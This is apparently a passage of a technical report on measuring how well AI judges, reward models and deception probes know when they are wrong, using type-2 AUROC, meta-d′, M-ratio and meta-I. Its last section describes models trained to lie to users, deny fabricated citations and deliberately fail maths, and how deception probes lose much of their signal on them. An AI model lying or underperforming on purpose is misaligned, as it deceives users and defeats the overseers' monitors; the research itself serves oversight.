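type-2 AUROC = (A − p²) / (2p(1 − p))

To see why, draw one bad case and one good case at random. The bad one scores higher with probability A. With probability p² the detector is right about both, which means the bad case is above the threshold and the good one below, so the bad case certainly scores higher. If the detector is wrong about both, the bad case certainly scores lower. In the remaining 2p(1 − p) of draws, the detector is right about one case and wrong about the other, and both lie on the same side of the threshold. The bad case then scores higher exactly when the right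 verdict is farther from the threshold than the wrong one. So A = p² + 2p(1 − p) × type-2 AUROC, and rearranging gives the formula. (Symmetry makes the comparison on one side of the threshold valid for all verdicts.)

| d′ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (p) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Type-1 AUROC (A) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Best type-2 AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

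For verdicts at least k from the threshold, Barrett and colleagues' equations give a type-2 hit rate of Φ(d′/2 − k)/Φ(d′/2) and a type-2 false-alarm rate of Φ(−d′/2 − k)/Φ(−d′/2). Integrating the resulting ROC curve gives a type-2 AUROC of 0.661 for a d′ of 1 and 0.800 for a d′ of 2. These two values are this report's own calculations, and a numerical check agrees with them.

A judge with a d′ of 1 and a type-2 AUROC of 0.66 is therefore using all the information behind its verdicts when it reports confidence. A judge with a d′ of 3 and a type-2 AUROC of 0.75 is losing much of that information, although its score is higher. The second judge is still the better choice for an operator who only wants errors sorted to the bottom. But its higher score comes from its higher d′, not from better confidence reports, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is better at recognizing its own errors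 or to expect its advantage to hold on harder cases.

This makes published figures hard to interpret. Steyvers and Peters show a type-2 AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions and describe the separation as modest. For a two-way verdict, 0.778 would be the highest possible value at a d′ of about 1.8 (own calculation), though the formula doesn't carry over directly to questions with more options. In Del and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of a single stated rating ranged from 0.57 on law to 0.79 on engineering. The models may be worse at recognizing their errors in law, or they may know less law. Servajean and Servajean found a rank correlation of 0.9 between type-2 AUROC and d′ across three models and three two-way tasks.

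Human data show the same problem. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six datasets of two-choice tasks and found that many depend strongly on task performance. One remedy is to convert the confidence data into meta-d′, which has the same units as d′. Rahnev also proposes a simpler correction, dividing the observed type-2 AUROC by the value that signal detection theory predicts. The two judges above would get 0.66/0.66 = 1 and 0.75/0.90 = 0.83, which puts them in the right order. But uninformative confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, so its ratio would be 0.76 at a d′ of 1 and 0.56 at a d′ of 3 (own calculation). Low ratios therefore can't be compared across detectors of different ability.

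### The effect of the threshold

The hypothetical monitor from the first section has a d′ of 2 and reviews 1,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive. In the table below, its confidence is the score's distance from the threshold, as it would be for a probe. The table also includes a batch in which half the transcripts are deceptive (own calculations, assuming equal spreads).

| | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 1 |
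|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Type-2 AUROC, 10% deceptive | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Type-2 AUROC, 50% deceptive | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The scores are the same in every column. At c = −1 the threshold runs through the middle of the honest transcripts, so the monitor wrongly flags 450 of them and correctly passes the other 450. These two groups lie at the same distances on either side of the threshold, so distance from the threshold doesn't separate them. At c = 1 the threshold runs through the middle of the deceptive transcripts. When deceptive transcripts are rare, most verdicts are correct passes of honest transcripts far below the threshold, and the type-2 AUROC is high.

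The low value of 0.57 is partly due to how confidence is measured. At c = −1, only 98 of the 548 transcripts the monitor flags are deceptive, while nearly all of its passes are right. If confidence were the probability that each verdict is right, given the score and the share of deceptive transcripts, most flags would get low confidence and most passes high confidence. The type-2 AUROC would then be 0.97 (own calculation). Two analysts using the same probe and threshold could therefore report 0.57 and 0.97 if they defined confidence differently.

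Type-2 AUROC depends on the detector's threshold even when the confidence measure is ideal. Barrett and colleagues calculated the best possible type-2 curve for a d′ of 1 with bad and good cases equally common. At a neutral threshold, it lies below the type-1 curve. When the threshold is 3 standard deviations above the average good case, the two curves nearly coincide, and the type-2 AUROC rises from 0.66 to about 0.76 (own calculation). A detector that strict flags almost nothing, so its verdict is almost always wrong on bad cases and right on good ones. Recognizing its errors is then almost the same task as recognizing bad cases.

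Rahnev found only a weak dependence on the type-1 threshold in people, but tested it on a single dataset with ten participants. The balanced row of the table is consistent with a weak effect, since a large shift in c lowers type-2 AUROC by only 0.05. The dependence is a greater risk for monitors, because they often combine rare bad cases with an extreme threshold. It is less of a risk for reward models, because if the order of the two answers is random, neither position has an advantage and a threshold of zero on the margin is neutral.

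### Answering or escalating

The main practical use of confidence is to act on some verdicts and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts the system keeps. For a detector with equal spreads, a neutral threshold and ideal confidence, accuracy rises as coverage falls (own calculations):

| Coverage | Accuracy at d′ = 1 | Accuracy at d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 84% |
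| 80% | 73% | 90% |
| 50% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 87% | 99% |

At a d′ of 1, the detector has to withhold more than half its verdicts to reach 80% accuracy. Its confidence is already as good as it can be, so only better discrimination would let it withhold fewer.

Type-2 AUROC alone isn't enough to predict how accurate a judge's verdicts are at a given confidence rating, because that also depends on the judge's overall accuracy. The judge with the four-point scale was right on 94% of the verdicts it rated 4. If it had been right on only half of all transcripts, with the same type-2 hit and false-alarm rates, that figure would have been 80% (own calculation).

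*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu et al., 2026) tested selective answering on open-ended questions. Its training method rewards a model for right answers, for agreement among right attempts at the same question, and for disagreement among wrong ones. Confidence is the degree to which 16 sampled answers agree in meaning. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy over four question sets stayed at about 33%, while the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Accuracy on the retained questions, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 0.50 to 0.55. This gain came from better ranking of answers by confidence, since overall accuracy had not improved.

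That summary measure can mislead in other comparisons. Yu and colleagues describe it as a measure of discrimination rather than calibration, but it also rises with accuracy, because if confidence is uninformative, accuracy at every level of coverage equals overall accuracy. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B for correctness alone, the measure rose from 0.57 to 0.62, while average accuracy rose from about 42% to 45%.

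An average over all coverage levels can also hide how a model performs at the strict thresholds a cautious operator would use. On the trivia questions, the Qwen model trained for consistency kept about 70% of its right answers at a threshold that let through 10% of the wrong ones. The original model kept less than 40%. Roughly half of all answers were right, so the trained model could answer about 40% of the questions at 88% accuracy, and the original at most 25% at 80% (own calculation). The difference looks smaller in their AUROCs, which were 0.91 for the trained model and 0.83 for the original.

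A model can also decide for itself whether to keep or withdraw an answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models this choice after each answer. The score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. The two rates give a type-2 ROC curve with a single point, and the area under it is (1 + score)/2.

Five models, including four versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99%, even though all its answers were right on four of the five tasks. Neither policy makes the retained answers more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 39 points, equivalent to an area under the curve of 0.70. But it scored 93 points on one task where its accuracy implies only two wrong answers out of 88. Without that task, its average would be 26 points (own calculations). Cacioli describes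 the rankings by accuracy and by selective withdrawal as largely inverted, but reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two measures, which is closer to no relationship.

For a monitor, the least confident verdicts aren't always the best ones to review. The monitor with a d′ of 2 at c = 0 misses 16 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 143 of the 900 honest ones. If a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks the 200 transcripts nearest the threshold, 8 misses and 71 false alarms remain. Checking all 227 flagged transcripts instead removes every false alarm but leaves all 16 misses (own calculation). Reviewing the least confident verdicts suits an operator who acts on flags automatically and is worried about misses. If a person already checks every flag, confidence is mainly useful for choosing which unflagged transcripts to check as well.

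## meta-d' and M-ratio: how much of the available information confidence uses

A detector with a higher d′ tends to get a higher type-2 AUROC, even if its confidence uses the available information no better. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, describe a measure that removes this advantage. They imagine an ideal observer whose verdict and confidence both come from the same score, with no loss of information. *Meta-d′* is the d′ this observer would need to produce the real system's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the d′ of the system's verdicts gives the *M-ratio*.

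An M-ratio of 1 means confidence uses all the information behind the verdicts, and a lower value means some of it is lost. The ratio can exceed 1, for example if a judge keeps reasoning after its verdict and learns something that improves its confidence rating.

### Fitting meta-d′

Suppose a judge reviews transcripts, flags or passes each one, and rates its confidence from 1 to 4. The calculation then goes as follows.

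1. Count how often the judge gave each rating, separately for deceptive transcripts it flagged, honest ones it flagged, honest ones it passed and deceptive ones it passed.
2. Calculate d′ and c from the verdicts alone, ignoring the ratings.
3. Take an ideal observer with some trial value D in place of d′, and put its verdict threshold at D × c/d′.
4. Give the observer three confidence thresholds on each side of the verdict threshold, which divide flags and passes into four ratings each. They can sit anywhere as long as they stay in order.
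5. Calculate how often the observer would give each rating in each of the four groups. For a deceptive transcript it has flagged, the chance of a rating of at least k is Φ(D/2 − t)/Φ(D/2 − m), where t is the confidence threshold for k and m is the verdict threshold.
6. Adjust D and the confidence thresholds until the observed counts are as probable as possible. The final D is meta-d′.

The third step is necessary because the ratings depend on the verdict threshold as well as on D. Maniscalco and Lau considered three ways of carrying the threshold over. Suppose a system has d′ = 3 and c = 1, so it flags 69% of bad cases and 0.6% of good ones. If c stays at 1, an ideal observer with D = 1 flags 31% of bad cases and 7% of good ones. Keeping the ratio c/d′ instead puts the threshold at one third, and the rates become 57% and 20%. The third option is to keep the likelihood ratio, which is how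 many times more probable the threshold score is for a bad case than for a good one. This moves the threshold to 3, where the observer flags fewer than 1% of bad cases. (The rates are this report's own calculations.) Maniscalco and Lau chose to keep c/d′ because it leaves the threshold in a similar place relative to the average scores for good and bad cases.

The fourth step lets the system give high ratings more readily on one side of the threshold than on the other. In one of Maniscalco and Lau's examples, an observer has a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold, and reports high confidence whenever the score is at least 1 from the threshold. It does so for 59% of its right verdicts and 14% of its wrong ones. If the cut-off moves to 0.76 for flags and 1.5 for passes, it reports high confidence for only 54% of its right verdicts but still 14% of its wrong ones. The type-2 ROC curve for all verdicts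 together is now lower, but meta-d′ is still 2 because the ratings on each side still follow the score exactly. For an operator who sorts flags and passes into a single queue by confidence, the ratings now separate right verdicts from wrong ones less well, and meta-d′ won't show it. Maniscalco and Lau acknowledge that one could reasonably count this as a loss of discrimination.

### A worked example

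Maniscalco and Lau also simulated an observer with imperfect confidence. It has a d′ of 2 and a neutral verdict threshold, but its confidence ratings come from a copy of the score with added random noise of standard deviation 1. The confidence thresholds are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 away from the verdict threshold. The table shows how such a judge would rate 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts (own calculation from their settings). It shows only the flags, since the passes are a mirror image.

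| Confidence rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts flagged (right) | 357 | 130 | 123 | 231 | 841 |
| Honest transcripts flagged (wrong) | 29 | 23 | 28 | 79 | 159 |

The verdicts give a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%, so d′ is 2. The next table compares the judge with two ideal observers whose confidence thresholds give correct flags the same ratings as the judge does (own calculations).

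| Share of flags rated at least | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 42% | 58% | 73% |
| Wrong flags, judge | 18% | 33% | 50% |
| Wrong flags, ideal observer with d′ = 2 | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Wrong flags, ideal observer with d′ = 1.07 | 19% | 32% | 50% |

The judge is far too confident in its wrong flags for an observer with a d′ of 2. Its confidence almost exactly matches that of an observer with a d′ of 1.07, the value Maniscalco and Lau obtained from ten million simulated trials. The M-ratio is 1.07/2, or about 0.54.

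"Share of the information" describes this number only loosely. The noisy copy of the score has its own d′ of 2/√2 = 1.41 (own calculation), so meta-d′ isn't the d′ of the evidence behind the ratings. Maniscalco and Lau call the measure descriptive rather than explanatory, since quite different faults could produce the same 1.07.

Two judges with the same meta-d′ give equally informative ratings, even if their M-ratios differ. Maniscalco and Lau therefore treat meta-d′ and its relation to d′ as answers to separate questions.

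### Three language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied this method to three language models from 2025, using three tasks that suit it because each has exactly two possible answers. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each prompt contained one sentence, and the model gave its answer and a confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. The sentiment task used 20,000 sentences because the models were so accurate on it that a smaller sample would have given a poor estimate. The other two tasks used 10,000 each.

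| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | d′ | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| | M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| | Type-2 AUROC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | d′ | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| | M-ratio | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | Type-2 AUROC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | d′ | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | M-ratio | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
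| | Type-2 AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The nine M-ratios run from 0.65 to 0.90, all clearly below 1. GPT-5's M-ratio is almost the same for sentiment as for speech or writing, although its type-2 AUROC is 0.87 for sentiment and 0.73 for speech or writing. The AUROC gap is therefore probably due to GPT-5 being better at judging sentiment, not better at recognizing its errors on that task. DeepSeek has its lowest type-2 AUROC on the missing word, but its M-ratio there is, if anything, the highest of its three.

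The rank correlation of 0.9 between type-2 AUROC and d′ comes from these nine combinations of model and task. The correlation between M-ratio and d′ is 0.45 (own calculation), which could easily be due to chance with only nine values.

DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher type-2 AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean picked this pair to illustrate how the two measures can disagree, but the pair differs in both model and task. When models were compared on the same task, as someone choosing a model would do, the two measures mostly agreed. Type-2 AUROC is more likely to mislead when someone applies a conclusion from one task to another.

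The table also shows that M-ratio can overstate how useful a model's confidence is for sorting its verdicts. On the missing-word task, Mistral has a meta-d′ of 0.86 and, by M-ratio, uses 69% of its information. An ideal observer with a d′ of 0.86, a neutral threshold and a fine-grained scale would have a type-2 AUROC of 0.64 (own calculation), but Mistral's is 0.55, so sorting its verdicts by confidence would help an operator little. Much of the gap probably comes from its ratings, since outside the sentiment task it used essentially two of the five levels, and ties pull an AUROC towards 0.5. Coarse use of the scale doesn't lower meta-d′ in the same way, because the fit takes the confidence thresholds as given.

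### Criticisms from psychology

Barrett and colleagues tested meta-d′ on simulated observers that depart from the ideal model. Meta-d′ fell below d′ when evidence decayed between the verdict and the confidence judgement, and rose above d′ when evidence kept accumulating, as it should. It changed little when they moved the thresholds. They concluded that meta-d′ was the best of the measures they examined.

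They have reservations about extreme rates and small samples. Because z changes steeply near 0 and 1, they suggest using meta-d′ only when the hit and false-alarm rates, including those of the fitted ideal observer, are between 5% and 95%. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% falls outside that range. It also wrongly flags only about ten of every 1,000 honest transcripts, so the distribution of confidence across wrong flags has to be estimated from those ten.

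When Barrett and colleagues simulated people with 50 trials each, estimates of meta-d′ varied more than estimates of d′. The meta-d′ estimates were also biased, upwards or downwards depending on which simulated people they excluded for extreme rates. The bias roughly disappeared in another simulation with 300 trials. The variation shrinks more slowly. Even with 10,000 sentences, the 95% interval for Mistral's M-ratio on the missing word runs from 0.58 to 0.81.

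Other psychologists have questioned whether M-ratio is independent of d′ and of a general tendency to report high confidence. Rahnev reviews this work, and the findings conflict. Shekhar and Rahnev found that M-ratio did not depend on task performance but did depend, in a complicated way, on how confident people tended to be. Guggenmos found that M-ratio correlated with d′ across people and was surprisingly unreliable.

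Rahnev compared 17 measures. To check that each one responds to the quality of confidence, Rahnev altered a few real ratings, lowering confidence by one point on some right answers and raising it by one point on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. Meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2% of trials altered, and to 0.72 with 6%. This sensitivity supports the measure's validity, but it also means that a few odd ratings in messy data can shift the result a good deal.

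Most of the measures agreed poorly between sessions with the same people. This is a serious problem for research on individual differences, because a person can complete only a limited number of trials. It is less serious for a language model, which can answer 10,000 questions in an afternoon, but a model's M-ratio may not stay the same when the prompt changes.

Two of the 17 measures come from explicit models of how confidence goes wrong. One of them, *meta-noise*, estimates how much a person's confidence thresholds vary from trial to trial. Meta-noise addresses the complaint that M-ratio describes a shortfall without explaining it, but it assumes that varying thresholds are the cause. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect but, according to Servajean and Servajean, still regards M-ratio as a good default.

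### When verdict and confidence come from one score

For deception probes and reward models there is a more basic problem, which follows from the definition. A probe's confidence is the distance of its score from the threshold. Suppose the scores of good and bad cases are normally distributed with equal spread. Among bad cases that the probe flags, the share with a confidence of at least k is then

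Φ(d′/2 − t)/Φ(d′/2 − c)

where t is the score at which confidence reaches k. This is the formula from step 5 of the fit, with D equal to d′. The same holds for the other three groups. An ideal observer with D = d′ therefore reproduces the probe's confidence exactly, and given enough data the fit will settle on that value. Meta-d′ equals d′, and the M-ratio is 1.

A nearly useless probe with a d′ of 0.2 has an M-ratio of 1, and so does an excellent one with a d′ of 3, at any threshold. Rescaling the confidence doesn't change the M-ratio, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores only relabels the confidence thresholds. Barrett and colleagues list the equality of meta-d′ and d′ among the attractions of meta-d′, since it defines perfect use of the evidence for a person. A probe meets this standard automatically because its confidence is the evidence itself.

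The result also applies to a judge that only rates from 0 to 10 how sure it is that a model lied, when a cut-off on that rating determines the verdict. M-ratio can be informative when the verdict and confidence are produced separately, as when a judge gives a verdict and then rates its confidence. It could also apply when a language model answers a yes-or-no question and a probe on its activations supplies the confidence.

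Real scores are never exactly normal with equal spreads, so a probe's M-ratio will usually differ from 1. Apart from sampling error, the difference reflects the shape of the distributions. In the unequal-spread detector from the first section, good scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the threshold at 1, d′ is 1.33. If a verdict counts as confident when its score is more than 1 away from the threshold, fitting only the flags gives a meta-d′ of 2.32 and an M-ratio of 1.7, while fitting only the passes gives a meta-d′ of 0.67 and an M-ratio of 0.5 (own calculations).

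The probe has one score, and its confidence uses all the information in that score whether or not it raises an alarm. The results could easily be misread as showing that its confidence tracks accuracy well when it raises an alarm but poorly when it doesn't. Maniscalco and Lau warned of this ambiguity, showing that an observer with unequal spreads can produce much the same data as one whose confidence tracks accuracy better for one answer than for the other.

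Combining the two sides doesn't reliably solve the problem. One of Barrett and colleagues' versions weights them by the number of flags and passes. With this weighting, the detector above happens to get an M-ratio of 0.99, but the same scores give 1.17 if the threshold is −0.5 (own calculation).

For reward models, if the order of the two answers is random, the margins for pairs where A is better mirror those for pairs where B is better, so the spreads are equal. The shape can still differ from a normal curve, for example if some pairs are much easier than others. If half the pairs have a d′ of 3 and half have a d′ of 0.5, and a margin above 1 counts as confident, the M-ratio of the margin is about 1.06 (own calculation). A developer who saw that figure might wrongly conclude that the reward model had gained extra information after choosing its answer.

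For single-score systems, it makes more sense to report discrimination and the slope of the ROC curve on the z scale directly. These measures describe the same departures without implying that the system reflects on its own verdicts.

### Cacioli's corrections

Cacioli ran into this problem in a study of metacognitive efficiency that used language models' answers to open-ended questions. The study tested four small models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B). Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Confidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.

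The first version of the paper reported M-ratios and differences between the models. But d′ and meta-d′ require a choice between two alternatives, and a model that answers "Who painted this?" makes no such choice. There are no "signal" and "no signal" questions, and the model always produces some answer. The method can be applied only by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of case, and confidence as both verdict and rating. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Cacioli explains in the second version that this keeps M-ratio near 1 by construction and that the remaining differences reflect unequal spreads. The old M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the slopes of the models' ROC curves on the z scale, as the single-score result predicts.

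The second version replaced M-ratio with a measure that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 2023, based on information theory:

meta-I = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before we see the confidence. I is the mutual information, the number of bits of that uncertainty that the confidence removes. Model C from the second section is right on 90% of questions, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. Once we know the confidence, four fifths of its answers are certain to be right. The rest have a 50% chance of being right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty each, so an average of 0.20 bits per answer remains. Meta-I is (0.47 − 0.20)/0.47, or 0.57 (own calculation). A model that always reports the same confidence scores 0, and one whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from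 wrong ones scores 1. Small samples inflate the measure, so Cacioli subtracts its average value when the confidences are randomly shuffled.

Meta-I works for open-ended questions because it doesn't need a two-way choice. With meta-I, the comparison between models reversed from the first version. Mistral, the least accurate model at 43%, now had the most informative confidence (meta-I of 0.33), and Gemma-2, the most accurate at 60%, had the least informative (0.14). On both question sets, the ranking by meta-I was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Cacioli was cautious about this result, suggesting that a better model's remaining errors might be harder to spot.

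Most of that pattern disappears in the third version because the labels were wrong. The scoring program had accepted only exact or near-exact matches to a listed answer, so a model that put the right answer in a longer phrase could lose the point. This hurt the most verbose model most. Cacioli changed the program to accept answers that contain a listed one and recalculated everything. The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on Natural Questions, and the paper no longer claims an inverse link. With only four models, a correlation of 0.80 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance one time in three (own calculation).

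The new labels changed several smaller findings too. With pop culture and sports included, pop culture is the best subject for three models and sports for the fourth, and science and technology is the worst for all four. The second version reported arts and literature as best for every model, which was true only among the four subjects it listed. Raising the temperature still lowers accuracy while leaving meta-I nearly unchanged for three of the models, though the fall in accuracy is less regular than the second version reported.

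If each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, Llama-3-Base's accuracy rises from 48% to 74% and Gemma-2's from 63% to 80%. The ranking of the four models by this gain now exactly matches their ranking by meta-I. Gemma-2's confidence is still the least informative of the four on both question sets.

More changes may follow, because human checkers found that 18% of the answers the new program still rejects are right, and this share varies between models by a factor of 2.4. Cacioli advises against treating the values as final, particularly for close comparisons between models.

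Meta-I also doesn't fully replace M-ratio, because it divides by the uncertainty about correctness, not by the information available to the confidence report. Two ideal observers with d′ values of 1 and 2 both have an M-ratio of 1, but their meta-I values are about 0.06 and 0.19 (own calculation, for a neutral threshold and equally common cases). In Cacioli's data, meta-I and type-2 AUROC put the four models in the same order on both question sets. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) applies several measures of this family to people matching faces. One variant, due to Dayan, compares a system with an ideal observer of the same d′, but open-ended questions have no d′. For such questions, nobody has yet found a good way to estimate how informative a model's confidence could have been, although we can measure how informative it is.

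### The rating scale

Confidence measures also depend on how the prompt asks for confidence. Dai and Wang asked the same questions with different rating scales. Averaged over seven models, the M-ratio was 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100 (averages calculated for this report from their figures). Every model had its highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale. When they repeated part of the test with other temperatures and prompts, the advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 stayed the same.

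M-ratios were lower on unusual scales. Across the six models tested on every scale, the average fell from 0.77 on the standard scale to 0.58 on a scale from 60 to 100 and 0.57 on a scale from 3 to 38. With the 3-to-38 scale, up to a fifth of a model's ratings were well outside the permitted range. Even changing the upper limit from 100 to 97 slightly lowered the M-ratio of all six models.

These numbers aren't M-ratios in Maniscalco and Lau's sense, however. Dai and Wang count a rating as confident if it is above 0.9 (or, in a second analysis, 0.95) after rescaling to 0–1. Their "meta-d′" is z of the share of right answers rated confident, minus z of the share of wrong answers rated confident. This is the type-2 d′, which Barrett and colleagues found to vary widely with the thresholds even when confidence is ideal. Dai and Wang's d′ applies the same formula to the same ratings, with the cut-off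 at the model's "own" decision criterion. It isn't clear what that criterion would be for a mathematics problem. As in Cacioli's first version, both halves of the ratio come from one table, and none of the three question sets consists of two-way choices.

With a fixed cut-off of 0.9, a model that ignored a change of scale and gave exactly the same ratings could also get a different score. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the standard scale and counts as confident, but on the scale from 60 to 100 it becomes 0.875 and doesn't. Dai and Wang found that the models roughly ignored the scale. The coarse scales have a similar problem, since only 10 exceeds 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 10, whereas both 19 and 20 do on the scale from 0 to 20.

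The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is less affected by this, because 19 and 95 fall on the same point after rescaling. It is reasonable evidence that asking for a rating out of 20 does no harm and may help. A developer can check this easily by having the same judge use both scales and comparing the type-2 AUROCs, which don't depend on a cut-off.

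## Deception and honesty probes: a weak signal or a misplaced threshold?

A deception probe that works well in one test may miss nearly every lie in the next. You can often tell from the AUROC and hit rate on the same test whether the cause is poor discrimination or a misplaced threshold. Meta-d′ and M-ratio can't help here, because a probe's verdict and confidence come from one score.

### How researchers build a probe

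To train a deception probe, researchers need activations from a model that is being deceptive and from the same model being honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced a simple way to collect them in 2025, now known as the Apollo probe. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. After each prompt, the researchers paste in the same factual statement, such as one about blue whales, as if the model had written it. Because the statement is identical, any difference in its activations must come from the instruction. The researchers cut off the last five tokens so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the two sets of activations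 at one layer of the model.

Cooney and colleagues designed an alternative, the Did-You-Lie probe. After the model replies, they ask it whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. In some training examples the model lies and then confesses, and in others it lies and then denies it, so answering "no" doesn't by itself show that the model was honest. They also tested a classifier that doesn't use activations. For this one, they ask the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation, and the classifier uses the difference in probability between "yes" and "no" on each.

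Probes usually combine token scores by averaging them or taking the highest. Averaging can hide one false sentence in a long honest report. Taking the highest score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on long transcripts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* uses two other methods, both learned from data. Attention pooling takes an average weighted toward the most informative tokens, and covariance pooling captures which features of the activations rise and fall together over the text.

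The last step is to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set theirs to give 1% false alarms on replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. This method needs no examples of lies, but it guarantees a 1% false-alarm rate only on text like Alpaca.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues first tested their detectors on lies that a prompt had asked for. They asked 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. Each question came with one of 128 prompts, of which 64 encouraged honesty and 64 encouraged lying.

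They then trained 13 models to lie without being prompted to, starting from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One treats the user as a woman, using feminine word forms when it translates her sentences into French, but answers no if she asks whether it knows her gender. Others deny making up citations or deliberately failing at mathematics. Each model states its hidden belief in its written reasoning, and the researchers kept only lies where that evidence was clear. For comparison, they used honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knows the user's hair colour. They trained new probes for each model.

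The table gives their medians, followed by this report's own calculations, which assume normally distributed scores with equal spread.

| | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, prompted lies | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, trained liars | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy, trained liars | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
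| *Own calculations for trained liars:* | | | |
| d′ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Balanced accuracy at 1% false alarms | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Highest balanced accuracy at any threshold | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.75) = 0.95. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the hit rate is then Φ(0.95 − 2.33), or about 8.5%, and the balanced accuracy is (0.085 + 0.99)/2 = 0.54. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is roughly what a strict threshold produces when the signal is weak, although it looks like chance.

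The Apollo probe's main problem is a loss of discrimination. Its d′ falls by half, from 1.90 on prompted lies to 0.95 on trained liars (own calculation), and the strict threshold hides most of the discrimination that remains. A neutral threshold would raise balanced accuracy on trained liars to 0.68, but it would not fix the probe, which would then flag 32% of honest answers.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the Did-You-Lie probe retains more signal than any other detector except the judge that reads the model's reasoning. It has the highest balanced accuracy of the three detectors in the table, but its median AUROC is the same as the Apollo probe's, so by that measure the two rank cases equally well.

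Probes with the same AUROC could differ this much in balanced accuracy for two reasons. The Did-You-Lie threshold may have flagged far more than 1% of the honest answers in this test. If the scores of lies and honest answers were equally spread, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would require about 13% false alarms and 43% hits, or an even more lenient threshold. Alternatively, the false-alarm rate really was about 1% and the scores of lies spread nearly twice as widely as those of honest answers, which would give a hit rate of 31% (own calculations). The Did-You-Lie probe would then be much better for a strict monitor, and the conclusion would hold for that use. The false-alarm rate on the test questions would distinguish between these explanations.

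These calculations are rough, because a median AUROC and a median balanced accuracy may come from different models. The assumption of equal spread is also doubtful. If it held, balanced accuracy on prompted lies could be at most 0.83 for Apollo and 0.79 for Did-You-Lie, but both probes scored slightly higher. Some of the lie labels may also be wrong, which would lower every detector's score.

The size of the fall is also uncertain, although there is a fall whichever figures are used. Cooney and colleagues say the figures for prompted lies come from the same models, but their separate results for the two original Qwen models average about 0.90 for both probes and 0.78 for unrelated questions.

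A language model acting as judge did much better on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had the advantage of reading the reasoning that the researchers had used to select the lies. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out separate reasoning, the judge scored only 0.53, while the Apollo probe scored 0.84.

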